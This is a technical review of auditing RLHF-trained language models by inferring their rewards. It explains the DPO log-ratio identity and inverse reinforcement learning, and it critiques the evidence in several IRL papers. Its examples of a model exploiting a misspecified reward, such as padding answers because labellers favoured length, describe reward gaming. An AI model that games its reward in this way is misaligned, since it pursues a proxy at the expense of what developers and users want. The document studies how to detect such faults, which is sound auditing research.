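# Detecting reward misspecification and inconsistent preferences in RLHF-trained language models by reward inference

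## RLHF, reward models and what it means to infer a reward

Reward inference means working backwards from what a language model writes or chooses to a reward function that would explain it. A reward function assigns a number to every possible answer to a prompt, with higher numbers for better answers. A large part of training a chat model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the model learns to score well on a reward that a second model has learned from human judgements. Developers cannot write down everything they want, so this reward is only an approximation, and a model can score well on it while doing something nobody wanted. An auditor who recovered the reward could look for such a fault directly, and could also check whether the model has stable preferences at all or whether its choices flip when someone rewords the question. One of the main methods reverses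 the mathematics of RLHF, so this section describes the training procedure first.

### How RLHF works

This report treats a language model as a *policy*, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, which gives the probability of each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word of a large amount of text, and at that stage it only continues documents. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), the pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B is given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush and then continues with text about a gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model that went through RLHF and related training, answers the same prompt in two sentences and stops.

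OpenAI's InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, is still the standard example of how this change comes about. The team hired about 40 contractors as labellers, who first wrote examples of good answers. The team then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such answers. The result is the *base policy*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is the model before RLHF and the reference for measuring what RLHF changed.

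In the second step the labellers compared answers. For each prompt they saw between four and nine and ranked them; a ranking of nine contains 36 pairwise comparisons. The team then trained a *reward model*, a language model whose last layer outputs a single number $r(x,y)$ in place of a next word, to predict which of two answers a labeller would pick. What connects the numbers to the picks is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

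$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, while a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Fitting the reward model means minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over the comparisons, where $y_w$ is the answer the labeller picked and $y_l$ is the other one. This pushes the predicted win rates towards those in the human data, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains.

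The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes no predictions. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero point, and shifted the scores so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged 0. In a cross-validation test, their reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose data they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time. However, the labellers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time.

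The third step needs no further human labels. The model writes an answer to one of about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) shifts probability towards answers that score well. The quantity to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

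The second term penalises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over answers drawn from the policy in training. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they become more different. A larger coefficient $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its starting point, as Lambert explains, but leaves the optimiser less free to increase reward. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit over-optimisation. The reward model was trained on answers like those the base policy produces, so its scores may mean very little for answers that are very different.

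### Running the objective backwards

The objective has an exact solution. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the derivation, and it is short. Fix one prompt $x$ and write the objective as a single average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum and the bracket into $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - r/\beta$. Since $r/\beta$ is the logarithm of $e^{r/\beta}$, the two terms merge into one logarithm, with $\pi$ on top and $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$ underneath. The bottom part is not yet a probability distribution, because it need not sum to 1 over all answers. Dividing it by its own sum,

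$$Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

makes it one. Call that distribution $\pi^*$. The quantity to minimise is then $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. No choice of $\pi$ can affect $Z(x)$, and the divergence reaches its lowest value, zero, only when the two distributions are identical. So the best policy is $\pi^*$ itself:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

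Ideal training, in other words, multiplies the base probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives the log-ratio identity:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Anyone with access to the probabilities that both models assign to an answer can compute the first term. The second term requires a sum over every possible answer, which is impractical. But it is the same for all answers to a given prompt, so it cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) gives the identity in this subtracted form, which is the useful one for an audit.

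Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, and the base policy gives each a probability of 50%. After training with $\beta = 0.1$, the first has 80% and the second 20%. The log ratios are $\ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47$ and $\ln(0.2/0.5) = -0.92$. They differ by $\ln 4$, or 1.39, so the rewards differ by $0.1 \times 1.39$, or about 0.14. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this difference means labellers pick the first answer 53% of the time. Because $\beta$ is so low, the model favours the first answer four to one even though labellers are almost evenly split.

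Calculating the size of the reward gap requires knowing $\beta$. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default but 0.5 for summarisation, and at 0.5 the same shift from 50/50 to 80/20 would imply a difference of 0.69. An auditor who has to guess $\beta$ can still rank the two answers correctly.

The base policy matters more. If it favours the first answer 90/10 and training ends at 80/20 as before, the reward difference (again at $\beta = 0.1$) is about $-0.08$. The second answer therefore has the higher reward, even though the model still gives the first answer four times out of five. The log ratio measures what training changed, so the answer a model gives most often need not be the one that training favoured.

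Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions whose difference depends only on the prompt produce the same Bradley–Terry preferences and the same optimal policy. Because of this prompt constant, we cannot use the log ratio to compare the rewards of the model's answers to different prompts. This is a mild case of non-identifiability, meaning that different reward functions can explain the same behaviour equally well.

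Rafailov and colleagues wanted the identity for training. When it is substituted into the Bradley–Terry formula, the constant cancels, so the probability of a human choice depends only on the two policies. One can then fit the policy directly to the comparisons, using the ordinary reward-model loss with $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ in place of $r$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training. This requires no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. They named the method direct preference optimisation (DPO), and researchers now call the quantity $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ the *implicit reward*. How well it ranks answers unlike those in the training data has to be tested experimentally. *LaSeR* (2025) cites earlier work that used the implicit reward diagnostically, to analyse how alignment training shifts a model's behaviour.

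### When the log ratio is the training reward

The identity gives an implicit reward for any policy that assigns positive probability only to answers the base policy could also produce. If $r$ is defined as $\beta$ times the policy's log ratio, then $Z(x)$ equals 1 and the policy is the exact optimum for that $r$. A model whose training stopped halfway or went wrong therefore has an implicit reward, just as a fully trained one does. The implicit reward equals the *training* reward, up to the prompt constant, only if training maximised this objective, with the same base policy and $\beta$, and reached the maximum.

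Real training departs from that in several ways. The objective for the final version of InstructGPT included an extra term that rewarded the model for predicting ordinary pretraining text. Ouyang and colleagues added it to repair drops in performance on public language benchmarks, and a log ratio would mix its effect with that of the reward. Lambert describes RLHF as one component of a longer process with many rounds. Developers now also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on tasks such as mathematics, where answers can be checked. Several recent developers train specialist models separately and then distil them into one student, with nine specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4. Such a student has no single training reward to recover, and it is not obvious which earlier model should count as the base policy.

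When a model only writes text, each new token leads to exactly one next state, the text so far plus that token. The terms for the intermediate states then cancel in a step-by-step version of the derivation, which reduces to the log ratio. But an agent that uses tools may get unpredictable replies. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) shows that when transitions are random in this way, the intermediate terms don't cancel, and the two policies' probabilities no longer give the exact reward.

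The other route, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), starts from behaviour, assumes that the behaviour is directed at some reward, and searches for a reward function that fits. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) pairs one answer from the trained model with one from the base policy for the same prompt, counts the trained model's answer as preferred, and fits a Bradley–Terry model to the pairs. The method assumes this preference without asking the model to compare the answers, and the assumption is reasonable if training did move the model towards higher reward.

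*IR$^3$* (2026) argues for fitting a separate reward network instead of using the implicit reward given by the log ratio. The implicit reward, it argues, is too closely tied to the policy's own probabilities to be decomposed, whereas an auditor can analyze a separate network feature by feature. The paper also says that IRL has so far seen limited use in auditing RLHF-trained models. Earlier work on language models had other aims. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extracted rewards from example texts to fine-tune models on them.

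In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) treat RLHF as a case of IRL. The reward model uses people's choices to estimate what they want. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) makes a similar connection and recommends IRL for probing learned reward models. An audit therefore infers a reward for a second time, from a model that developers trained using the first inferred reward.

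### The intended objective, the labels, the training reward and the inferred reward

"The model's objective" can refer to four things. The *intended objective* is what the developers want the model to pursue, which no one writes down in full. The *labels* are comparisons that particular people made under particular instructions. The *training reward* is the function that training optimised, usually a reward model. The *inferred reward* is the function an auditor fits to the finished model.

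InstructGPT shows that the intended objective, the labels and the training reward can differ even when everyone does their job well. During training, Ouyang and colleagues prioritised helpfulness to the user, but for the final evaluation they asked labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". The training labels therefore departed from the intended objective by design. Customers had also written most of the prompts, and the labellers had to guess what they meant. The training reward differed from the labels in turn, as the reward models got more than a quarter of the comparisons wrong, partly because the labellers themselves disagreed.

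*Reward misspecification* is a difference between the training reward and the intended objective, whether it comes from the labels or from fitting the reward model to them. Imperfect learning is a difference between the training reward and what the policy learned from it. Suppose the developers want accurate answers, but the labellers are in a hurry and tend to choose the longer of two. The reward model learns to reward length, and the trained policy pads its answers. This is misspecification, because the policy learned the training reward perfectly but that reward differs from what the developers wanted. Now suppose the reward model scores accuracy correctly, but the accurate answers during training happened to be mostly long, and the policy learned to favour length instead. This is imperfect learning, because the training reward matches the intended objective and the policy learned something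 else from it.

Both models pad their responses, so a reward inferred from either one will favor length. An auditor needs to see the training reward or the labels to tell the two cases apart. It is also possible that neither fault is present and the inference was wrong, for instance because length correlates with another feature that the fitted function left out.

Experiments can remove part of the difficulty by starting from a known reward. Bou and colleagues trained a model against a toxicity classifier and then compared the inferred reward with that classifier. A match is evidence that the method recovered the training reward, but it does not show whether that reward was misspecified, which depends on how well the classifier captures what people mean by "toxic".

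### Inconsistent preferences

So far we have assumed that there is one scoring of the answers to find. A model's preferences are *inconsistent* when no single ranking explains its choices. This can happen in several ways, and the examples here are mostly invented.

A model that compares summaries in pairs has cyclic preferences if it picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. No three reward values can match all of these choices. The Bradley–Terry model is stricter than a ranking because it also requires odds to multiply. If A beats B at four to one and B beats C at four to one, A must beat C at sixteen to one.

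An order effect occurs when a model reverses its preference between two options only because their order was swapped. For example, it might pick whichever option it sees first. Rafailov and colleagues, who used GPT-4 to judge summaries, randomised the order for every evaluation. Randomising spreads any order effect evenly over the two sides, but it does not make the judge consistent.

Wording effects are reversals caused by the phrasing of the question. In the same experiment, GPT-4 compared summaries of forum posts from a DPO-trained model with summaries from a PPO-trained model. DPO won 47% of the time when the prompt asked which summary better covered the important points, and 54% when the prompt also asked for no unimportant detail. Human raters preferred DPO 58% of the time. GPT-4's preferred system therefore changed with the prompt, though this is not purely a wording effect, because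 the second prompt added a criterion.

Lastly, a model's stated preferences can differ from the ones it acts on. For example, when asked, a model might answer that it prefers to keep its responses short, but then write long ones.

Fitting a reward does not by itself reveal any of this. Suppose each preference in the cycle above holds in 80% of comparisons, and each pair is compared equally often. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores for A, B and C are then equal, so they predict a 50% chance of either choice for every pair. Because the scores alone make a strong but circular preference look like indifference, the auditor also has to check how well they predict the choices. The auditor should tolerate some reversals, since the formula is probabilistic and allows for occasional ones as noise.

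The implicit reward cannot reveal a preference cycle, because it gives each answer to a prompt a single number, and numbers can always be ranked without a cycle. It is also compatible with a preference that reverses between two wordings of a prompt, because the reward depends on both prompt and answer and can score the same answer differently under each wording. The reversal is an inconsistency only if someone decides that the wording should not matter, which is often easy to decide but is not for the two summarisation prompts.

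### Rival readings of an inferred reward

Researchers disagree about what the fitted reward function represents. In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) treat a model's outputs as revealing its reward, and claim that their variant of IRL captures the true incentives the model learned during RLHF. The same five researchers are more cautious in *The Alignment Auditor*. They argue that a single estimate may be overconfident and propose that auditors use a posterior, a probability distribution over the reward functions consistent with the data. A stronger objection is that no amount of behavioural data determines a unique reward, so choosing among candidates requires assumptions. Sun and van der Schaar note that reward models in IRL are not unique and that different assumptions lead to different ones. The most sceptical view is that a model may have no single preference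 ranking, and that a procedure that always returns one will do so even then.

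## The view that a model's outputs reveal the reward it was trained on

If training pushed a model towards higher reward, its answers should on average score higher after training than before. An auditor could collect answers from before and after training, look for a function that gives the later ones higher scores, and treat it as an estimate of the training reward. The auditor needs only these samples, not the training logs, the reward model or the probabilities that either version of the model assigns to its answers.

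There is a theoretical reason to expect this to work. Suppose we train a classifier to tell the two models' answers apart, and let $D(y)$ be its estimated probability that answer $y$ came from the trained model. In their survey of IRL for language models, Sun and van der Schaar turn such a classifier into a reward with the formula $\log D - \log(1-D)$. They compare human demonstrations with a model's own attempts, but the formula works for any two sources. With equal numbers of answers from each, the best possible classifier has $D = \pi/(\pi+\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so the reward is $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is the log ratio behind DPO without the factor $\beta$. In principle, then, samples alone are enough to recover this log ratio, and it matches the training reward if training reached its optimum.

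The best case for this view so far is *Insights from the Inverse* (2024), in which Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues extract rewards from language models already trained with RLHF. They knew of no earlier attempt to do this, and they report recovering rewards that predict human judgements with up to 85% accuracy.

### Maximum-margin IRL

The method they adapted comes from robotics. It describes behaviour by a list of numbers called features, $\phi$, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them, $w^\top\phi$. It then looks for weights under which the "expert", the agent whose reward one wants to know, beats every other policy by a margin:

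$$w^\top \mu_E \;\ge\; w^\top \mu(\pi) + 1$$

Here $\mu_E$ and $\mu(\pi)$ are the expected features of the expert and of another policy. The margin of 1 is arbitrary, because doubling the weights $w$ doubles the margin. The algorithm in Joselowitz and colleagues' paper therefore caps the length of $w$ at 1 and maximizes the margin.

In Joselowitz and colleagues' version for language models, the expert is the RLHF-trained model, and the features of an output $o$ are the hidden state $h(o)$ that the base model computes from it. They froze the base model and trained only a linear layer on top, $\hat R(o) = w^\top h(o) + b$. Each training pair has an output $o^+$ from the RLHF-trained model and an output $o^-$ from the base model, for the same prompt. The loss is $\max(-x, -2x)$, where $x = \hat R(o^+) - \hat R(o^-)$, so it is $-3$ when $x = 3$ and $6$ when $x = -3$. They wanted this asymmetry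 because their application was toxicity, where giving the toxic output the higher reward is the worse mistake.

They also argue that a linear reward is easy to audit, since each weight shows whether the model favours or avoids one feature. This would be true of a feature like the number of slurs, but the coordinates of a hidden state have no obvious meaning. The experiments evaluate the scores of whole sentences rather than the weights.

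### What the experiments found

In the first test, the team fine-tuned Pythia-70M, a small open model with 70 million parameters, on 500 sentences of the form "The {entity} is {adjective}", half with a toxic adjective and half without. They then ran RLHF with a simple reward of about +0.5 for a listed non-toxic adjective, −0.5 for a toxic one, −0.3 if both appeared and 0 if neither did. The model's 500 completions included 151 toxic adjectives before RLHF and none afterwards.

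When the team used the inferred reward to classify the sentences, its precision (the share of positive classifications that were right) was 0.75 and its recall (the share of actual positives it found) was 0.90. Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they are identical, was 0.40. This is better than it looks, because the known reward splits the sentences into little more than two groups. Even an inferred reward that perfectly separated two equal groups would have a tau of only about 0.5 to 0.7, depending on how the formula handles ties.

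The main experiments used Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters, and the training reward was a toxicity classifier. On 500 held-out comments from Jigsaw, a dataset of online comments that people had labelled as toxic or not, the reward inferred from the smaller model was 84.15% accurate and the reward inferred from the larger model was 88.52% accurate. Joselowitz and colleagues report that both figures are slightly higher than the training reward's accuracy.

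They then used each inferred reward to train the starting model again, over 15 random seeds, to test whether it had the same effect as the original reward. The table shows the probability of toxic output on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings used to test whether models produce toxic continuations.

| Stage | 70M | 410M |
|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 12.38% | 23.65% |
| RLHF with the original reward | 6.71 ± 0.37% | 22.16 ± 1.16% |
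| RLHF with the inferred reward | 6.15 ± 1.02% | 22.29 ± 0.55% |
| RLHF with a reward inferred after failed RLHF | 16.51 ± 3.24% | 23.60 ± 0.46% |

For the 70M model, the inferred reward did about as well as the original. Joselowitz and colleagues describe the result as a significant improvement, but the 0.56-point difference is well within the spread across seeds. The 410M result is weak evidence either way because the original RLHF had little effect, which left little for the inferred reward to reproduce.

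The last row comes from RLHF runs that had failed. Toxicity scores were nearly the same before and after those runs, and the rewards inferred from them were poor. The 70M reward classed every test comment as non-toxic, and the 410M reward recognised only 18.4% of the toxic comments. Joselowitz and colleagues conclude that IRL can diagnose bad RLHF. The method found little when little had changed, which is reassuring, but the fault it detected was a failure to learn, which a direct comparison of toxicity before and after training also shows. A model that had thoroughly learned a bad reward would behave very differently from its base model and would look like a success on this test.

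Finally, the team edited sentences and checked how the scores changed. Adding abuse to a comment about Balkan history lowered the 410M reward from 16.02 to −9.58, much as it lowered the training reward from 5.19 to −1.92. The 70M reward also fell, from 15.87 to 1.77, but stayed positive. The inferred rewards matched the training reward less well when the team harmlessly paraphrased a polite notice about deleting an article. The training reward barely changed (5.21 to 5.28), but the inferred rewards fell by more than half, from 14.29 to 6.62 and from 18.28 to 7.75, so they depended on something in the sentence that had little effect on the training reward.

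### The scale of the reward is arbitrary

The printed loss has no lower bound. Once the weights rank the pairs well enough to make the total loss negative, each doubling of the weights doubles the reward gap in every pair and makes the loss twice as negative. The size of the rewards therefore depends on when training stops. The offset $b$ is also arbitrary, as it is in any reward fitted to comparisons.

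For the main runs, Joselowitz and colleagues also list a minimum margin and a penalty factor, both set to 5 for the 70M model and 10 for the 410M model. Neither appears in the printed formula. If the loss ignored any lead beyond the margin, it would have a minimum, but the choice of margin would then set the scale of the reward. They interpret the wider gap between toxic and non-toxic comments under the 410M reward (about 26 points, against 10 under the 70M reward) as better performance, but they had also set the margin twice as high for the 410M model.

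The arbitrary offset matters when sentences are classified by whether their reward is above or below zero. In the failed 70M run, the two groups of comments had average scores of 406.15 and 407.34, so every comment was classified as non-toxic. Yet those averages are more than one standard deviation apart, so the scores did carry some information about toxicity. For the successful 70M run, an appendix reports that 99.2% of non-toxic comments and 50% of toxic ones were classified correctly, which gives an accuracy of 74.6% on a balanced test set, not 84.15%. A different cut-off could explain most of the difference. If the scores were normally distributed with the reported averages and spreads, a cut-off midway between the two averages would classify about 83% of comments correctly.

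Joselowitz and colleagues also compared the reward functions from 60 successive training epochs. Eight of them classified well but gave quite different scores, some mainly penalising toxicity and others mainly rewarding its absence. The team sees this non-identifiability as a strength, because each function might reflect a different human preference. But all 60 come from one training run, under a loss that doesn't fix the scale of the rewards, so some of the variety may only reflect what the weights happened to be at each epoch.

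### Where the training pairs came from

The theoretical argument works only if the pairs come from the two models. In the toy test they did, but the team filtered the outputs, keeping only the RLHF-trained model's non-toxic ones and the base model's toxic ones. This discarded 349 of the base model's 500 completions, including 132 that used adjectives on neither the toxic nor the non-toxic list, mostly made-up words. The known reward gave such words 0, compared with +0.5 for a listed non-toxic adjective, and RLHF reduced the number of these completions from 132 to 1. The filter therefore removed a second large effect of the reward from the data before inference began.

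The main experiments seem not to have used the models' outputs. The method section describes sampling from both models, but the training details say that in each epoch the team took 50 toxic and 50 non-toxic sentences from a pool of 1,500. The Jigsaw training split has exactly 1,500 comments, 750 of each kind. The team explain that toxic comments stand for text from before RLHF and non-toxic ones for text from after it, and they call this a setup with "perfect demonstrations".

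If that is right, the RLHF-trained model contributed nothing to the accuracies of 84% and 89%. Human commenters wrote the text, human labellers decided which sentence in each pair was better, and the base model supplied the features. Fitting the same layer to the same comments would therefore have produced the same decent toxicity classifier if RLHF had rewarded something else or had never been run.

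RLHF nearly halved toxicity in the 70M model and barely changed it in the 410M model, yet the reward inferred from the 410M model was more accurate. If the inferred reward came from the change in behaviour, the 70M model's reward should have been easier to infer. The result would make sense if accuracy depends mainly on how well the frozen features separate toxic from non-toxic text, since larger models tend to have better features.

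The failed runs are harder to interpret for the same reason. For these runs, the team does describe the pairs as products of the bad RLHF, so the difference between successful and failed runs may reflect a change of data source as well as a change in training quality.

These problems don't count against the idea itself, and later work samples its pairs properly. For example, in *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train a reward network to pick out the RLHF-trained model's response from a set where all the others come from the base model. They also claim less, because they look for a reward that explains the shift in behaviour, which need not be the exact training reward.

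### Why accuracy cannot show misspecification

Even with well-sampled pairs, accuracy against human labels would be the wrong measure for an audit. If the labels represent the intended objective, the training reward is misspecified on exactly the sentences where it disagrees with them. Suppose it disagrees on 20 sentences out of 100. An inferred reward that matched the training reward perfectly would get the same 20 wrong and be 80% accurate. One that got a different 20 wrong would also be 80% accurate, but it would match the training reward on only 60 sentences and reveal none of its faults. An inferred reward that was 100% accurate would make the training reward appear to have no faults.

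The auditor therefore needs to know whether the inferred rewards repeat the training reward's mistakes, so it isn't good news that they were more accurate than the training reward. Any competent toxicity classifier could agree with the training reward on sentences that reward gets right, but agreement on its mistakes is hard to explain unless the method picked up something about that particular reward.

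An appendix to the paper compares the inferred 410M reward with the training reward on 500 test comments. The two agreed on 72.0% of the comments, and on 14.6% the inferred reward was right and the training reward was wrong. Joselowitz and colleagues present the second figure as a sign of enhanced capability. The inferred reward classified 95.2% of toxic and 74.0% of non-toxic comments correctly, or 84.6% overall. These figures imply that the training reward got 83 comments wrong and that the inferred reward repeated only about 10 of those mistakes. Two unrelated classifiers would share a few mistakes by chance, so there is very little sign that the inferred reward reproduced the training reward's faults.

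One of the edited sentences, for example, told someone to stop changing a Wikipedia page and ended with an insult. The training reward gave it a mildly positive score of 1.28, so the classifier had apparently failed to detect the insult. The inferred 410M reward gave it −8.74. An auditor relying on the inferred score would conclude that training had discouraged such insults, and would miss the flaw in the training reward.

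The retraining test has a similar weakness. Any good toxicity classifier used as a reward will make a model less toxic, whether or not it resembles the original reward. Checking whether the retrained model has the same unwanted behaviors as the first model would be more informative.

### Failure-aware IRL

Five of the seven researchers returned to the problem in October 2025. They sampled 20,000 pairs for each model family, each with one completion from the base model and one from the RLHF-trained model for the same prompt. The models were again small, from 135 million to 410 million parameters, and the training reward was again a toxicity classifier. Patel and colleagues argue that ordinary IRL wastes information by treating all pairs alike. Most pairs are easy, and many different rewards rank them correctly. The pairs that the current estimate ranks incorrectly or scores almost equally,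 which they call failures, should be more useful for identifying the correct reward.

Their reward is the sum of two linear heads on the same frozen features. The base head, with weights $\theta_D$, trains on all pairs, and the failure head, with weights $\theta_F$, trains only on the failures. With the two offsets merged into a single $b$, the total is

$$R(o) = (\theta_D + \theta_F)^\top h(o) + b$$

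In this linear form, two heads can express no more than one, so the two designs differ only in how they train. The experiments use a two-layer network instead of the linear heads and take the features from a separate sentence-embedding model.

There are two ways to flag a failure. The first needs no labels and flags a pair when the RLHF-trained model's output leads by less than a threshold $\gamma_t$. The threshold changes during training, so that the method corrects clear errors before subtle ones. The second uses toxicity labels, and flags a pair when the reward has the wrong sign for either output. At each step $t$ of training, the method minimises

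$$L_{\text{all}} + \lambda_t\left(L_{\text{flagged}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \theta_F\rVert^2\right)$$

where $L_{\text{all}}$ is a base loss on all pairs and $L_{\text{flagged}}$ is a failure loss on a sample of the flagged ones. The base loss can be a maximum-margin loss, which is zero once the lead reaches $M$, or a maximum-entropy loss, which is the Bradley–Terry loss with a temperature $\tau$. The failure loss has the same form but requires a larger margin or uses a lower temperature. The weight $\lambda_t$ starts at 10 and decays, so the method attends to failures mostly at the start.

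The table shows the results on the Pythia-410M pairs. F1 combines precision and recall, and AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Lower STARC is better, because it measures distance from the training reward, ignoring scale and offset.

| Method | F1 | AUC | STARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum-margin IRL | 0.747 | 0.894 | 0.686 ± 0.002 |
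| Maximum-entropy IRL | 0.760 | 0.885 | 0.709 ± 0.003 |
| Failure-aware, maximum-margin, flagged by label | 0.749 | 0.904 | 0.669 ± 0.007 |
| Failure-aware, maximum-entropy, flagged by label | 0.757 | 0.909 | 0.628 ± 0.016 |
| Failure-aware, maximum-margin, flagged by lead | 0.770 | 0.898 | 0.850 ± 0.037 |
| Failure-aware, maximum-entropy, flagged by lead | 0.802 | 0.922 | 0.822 ± 0.011 |

Patel and colleagues' table contradicts their claim that the version without labels has the lowest STARC distance, an improvement of up to 24%. Without labels, the maximum-margin version is 24% further from the training reward than ordinary maximum-margin IRL, and the maximum-entropy version is 16% further away than its own baseline. The latter is also the best classifier in the table, which illustrates why accuracy is a poor guide to how well a method recovers the training reward. Only the versions that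 had toxicity labels got closer to that reward.

The other results measure classification or retraining. On 10,000 Jigsaw comments, failure-aware IRL correctly classified 1,001 that ordinary IRL got wrong, while ordinary IRL correctly classified 457 that failure-aware IRL got wrong, a net gain of 5.4 percentage points for failure-aware IRL. The advantage was large for obscene comments (496 to 89) and small for threats (31 to 24). Retraining a 360-million-parameter model with the failure-aware reward brought toxicity down to about 6%, compared with 9% for the ordinary IRL reward and 4% for the original reward. These improvements are useful to anyone who wants a toxicity reward, but they don't show that the method found the original one.

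Every method also did worse when few pairs went from a toxic base output to a non-toxic trained one, and failure-aware IRL could then fall behind the baselines. Patel and colleagues recommend curating the data to include enough such pairs. In a real audit, this requires knowing in advance that training changed the toxicity of outputs.

### The theorem about failures

Patel and colleagues also offer a proof that failures reduce non-identifiability. The difference in features within a pair is $d = h(o^+) - h(o^-)$. Ordinary IRL accepts any weights $\theta$ with $\theta^\top d \ge 0$ for every pair. Failure-aware IRL also requires $\theta^\top d_f \ge M$ for each flagged pair, with $M > 0$. Their theorem is that failure-aware IRL accepts a strictly smaller set of weights than ordinary IRL.

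The new constraint always shrinks the set of allowed weights, because setting all the weights to zero satisfies every original constraint and violates the new one. But an auditor cares about which *rankings* of outputs are ruled out, and the new constraint rules out almost none. Suppose some weights give the preferred output in a flagged pair a lead of 0.1, and the required margin is 0.8. Multiplying all the weights by 8 meets the requirement, keeps every other constraint satisfied and leaves every ranking unchanged. Any positive lead can be scaled up in this way, so the only rankings excluded are those with an exact tie on a flagged pair. In the version proved in the appendix, where ordinary pairs already have a margin $M$ and flagged pairs get a larger one, not even ties are newly excluded.

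Limiting the length of $\theta$ would prevent this rescaling, and the margin would then exclude some rankings. It might exclude the correct one if the training reward scores two outputs almost equally, because that reward could not meet a large margin. In the objective above, the only penalty on length applies to the failure head, and it weakens as $\lambda_t$ decays.

A corollary claims that variation between runs and distance from the true reward cannot increase, but this does not follow from the theorem. Removing the middle value from −1, 0 and 1 makes a smaller set with a larger variance, and removing the true reward from a set doesn't bring the rest closer to it. The results are also evidence against the corollary, since the reported spread in STARC is larger for the failure-aware versions (between 0.007 and 0.037) than for the two baselines (0.002 and 0.003).

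The proof for the maximum-entropy loss has a separate error. It assumes that lowering the temperature always raises the loss on a flagged pair, but this is true only when the preferred output scores lower than the other. If the preferred output scores 0.5 higher, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces the loss from 0.47 to 0.31. The pairs the method is designed to flag include near-ties in which the preferred output scores slightly higher. Giving failures more weight, the other option, does raise the loss, and fewer reward functions stay below any fixed threshold. But adding a constant to the loss would have the same effect without changing which reward fits best.

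Mislabelled pairs are a more practical worry. The method always labels the RLHF-trained model's output as the better one, but both models sample their outputs at random, so the label is sometimes wrong. In the earlier example, training moved the probabilities of a prompt's two possible answers from 50/50 to 80/20. Half of the sampled pairs contain the same answer twice and are uninformative. The trained model gives the better answer in another 40% of pairs and the worse one in the remaining 10%, so one in five of the informative pairs is mislabelled.

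With strict constraints, the correctly labelled pairs require the first answer to score at least as high as the second, and the mislabelled pairs require the reverse, so only a tie satisfies both. If any of these pairs is flagged, no reward satisfies the constraints. The training loss is softer, so the correct pairs can outweigh the mislabelled ones. But as the estimate improves, the pairs where it disagrees with the label will increasingly be the mislabelled ones, and the method emphasises these pairs. This may be part of why the version without labels moved away from the training reward, although Patel and colleagues did not test that explanation. They acknowledge that their flagging rule can mistake an ambiguous preference for an error.

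### What later work credits to these papers

Bou and colleagues, who are from the same group, write in their literature review that Joselowitz and colleagues uncovered preference inconsistencies and that Sun and van der Schaar diagnosed reward misspecification, but neither description matches what the cited paper reports.

Joselowitz and colleagues did not test for inconsistent preferences. They did not ask a model to choose between options, look for cycles or swap the order of two answers. Their closest result is the paraphrase that more than halved the inferred reward. But that instability was in the fitted function, and the training reward was steady on the same sentences. The fitted function also could not have contained a cycle, because no function that gives each output a single score can.

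Sun and van der Schaar's survey is mostly about building reward models to train language models. They treat text generation as a decision problem with a missing reward, and review ways to obtain one from human comparisons, demonstrations or checkable answers. They report no experiment that infers a reward from a trained model and compares it with what the developers intended.

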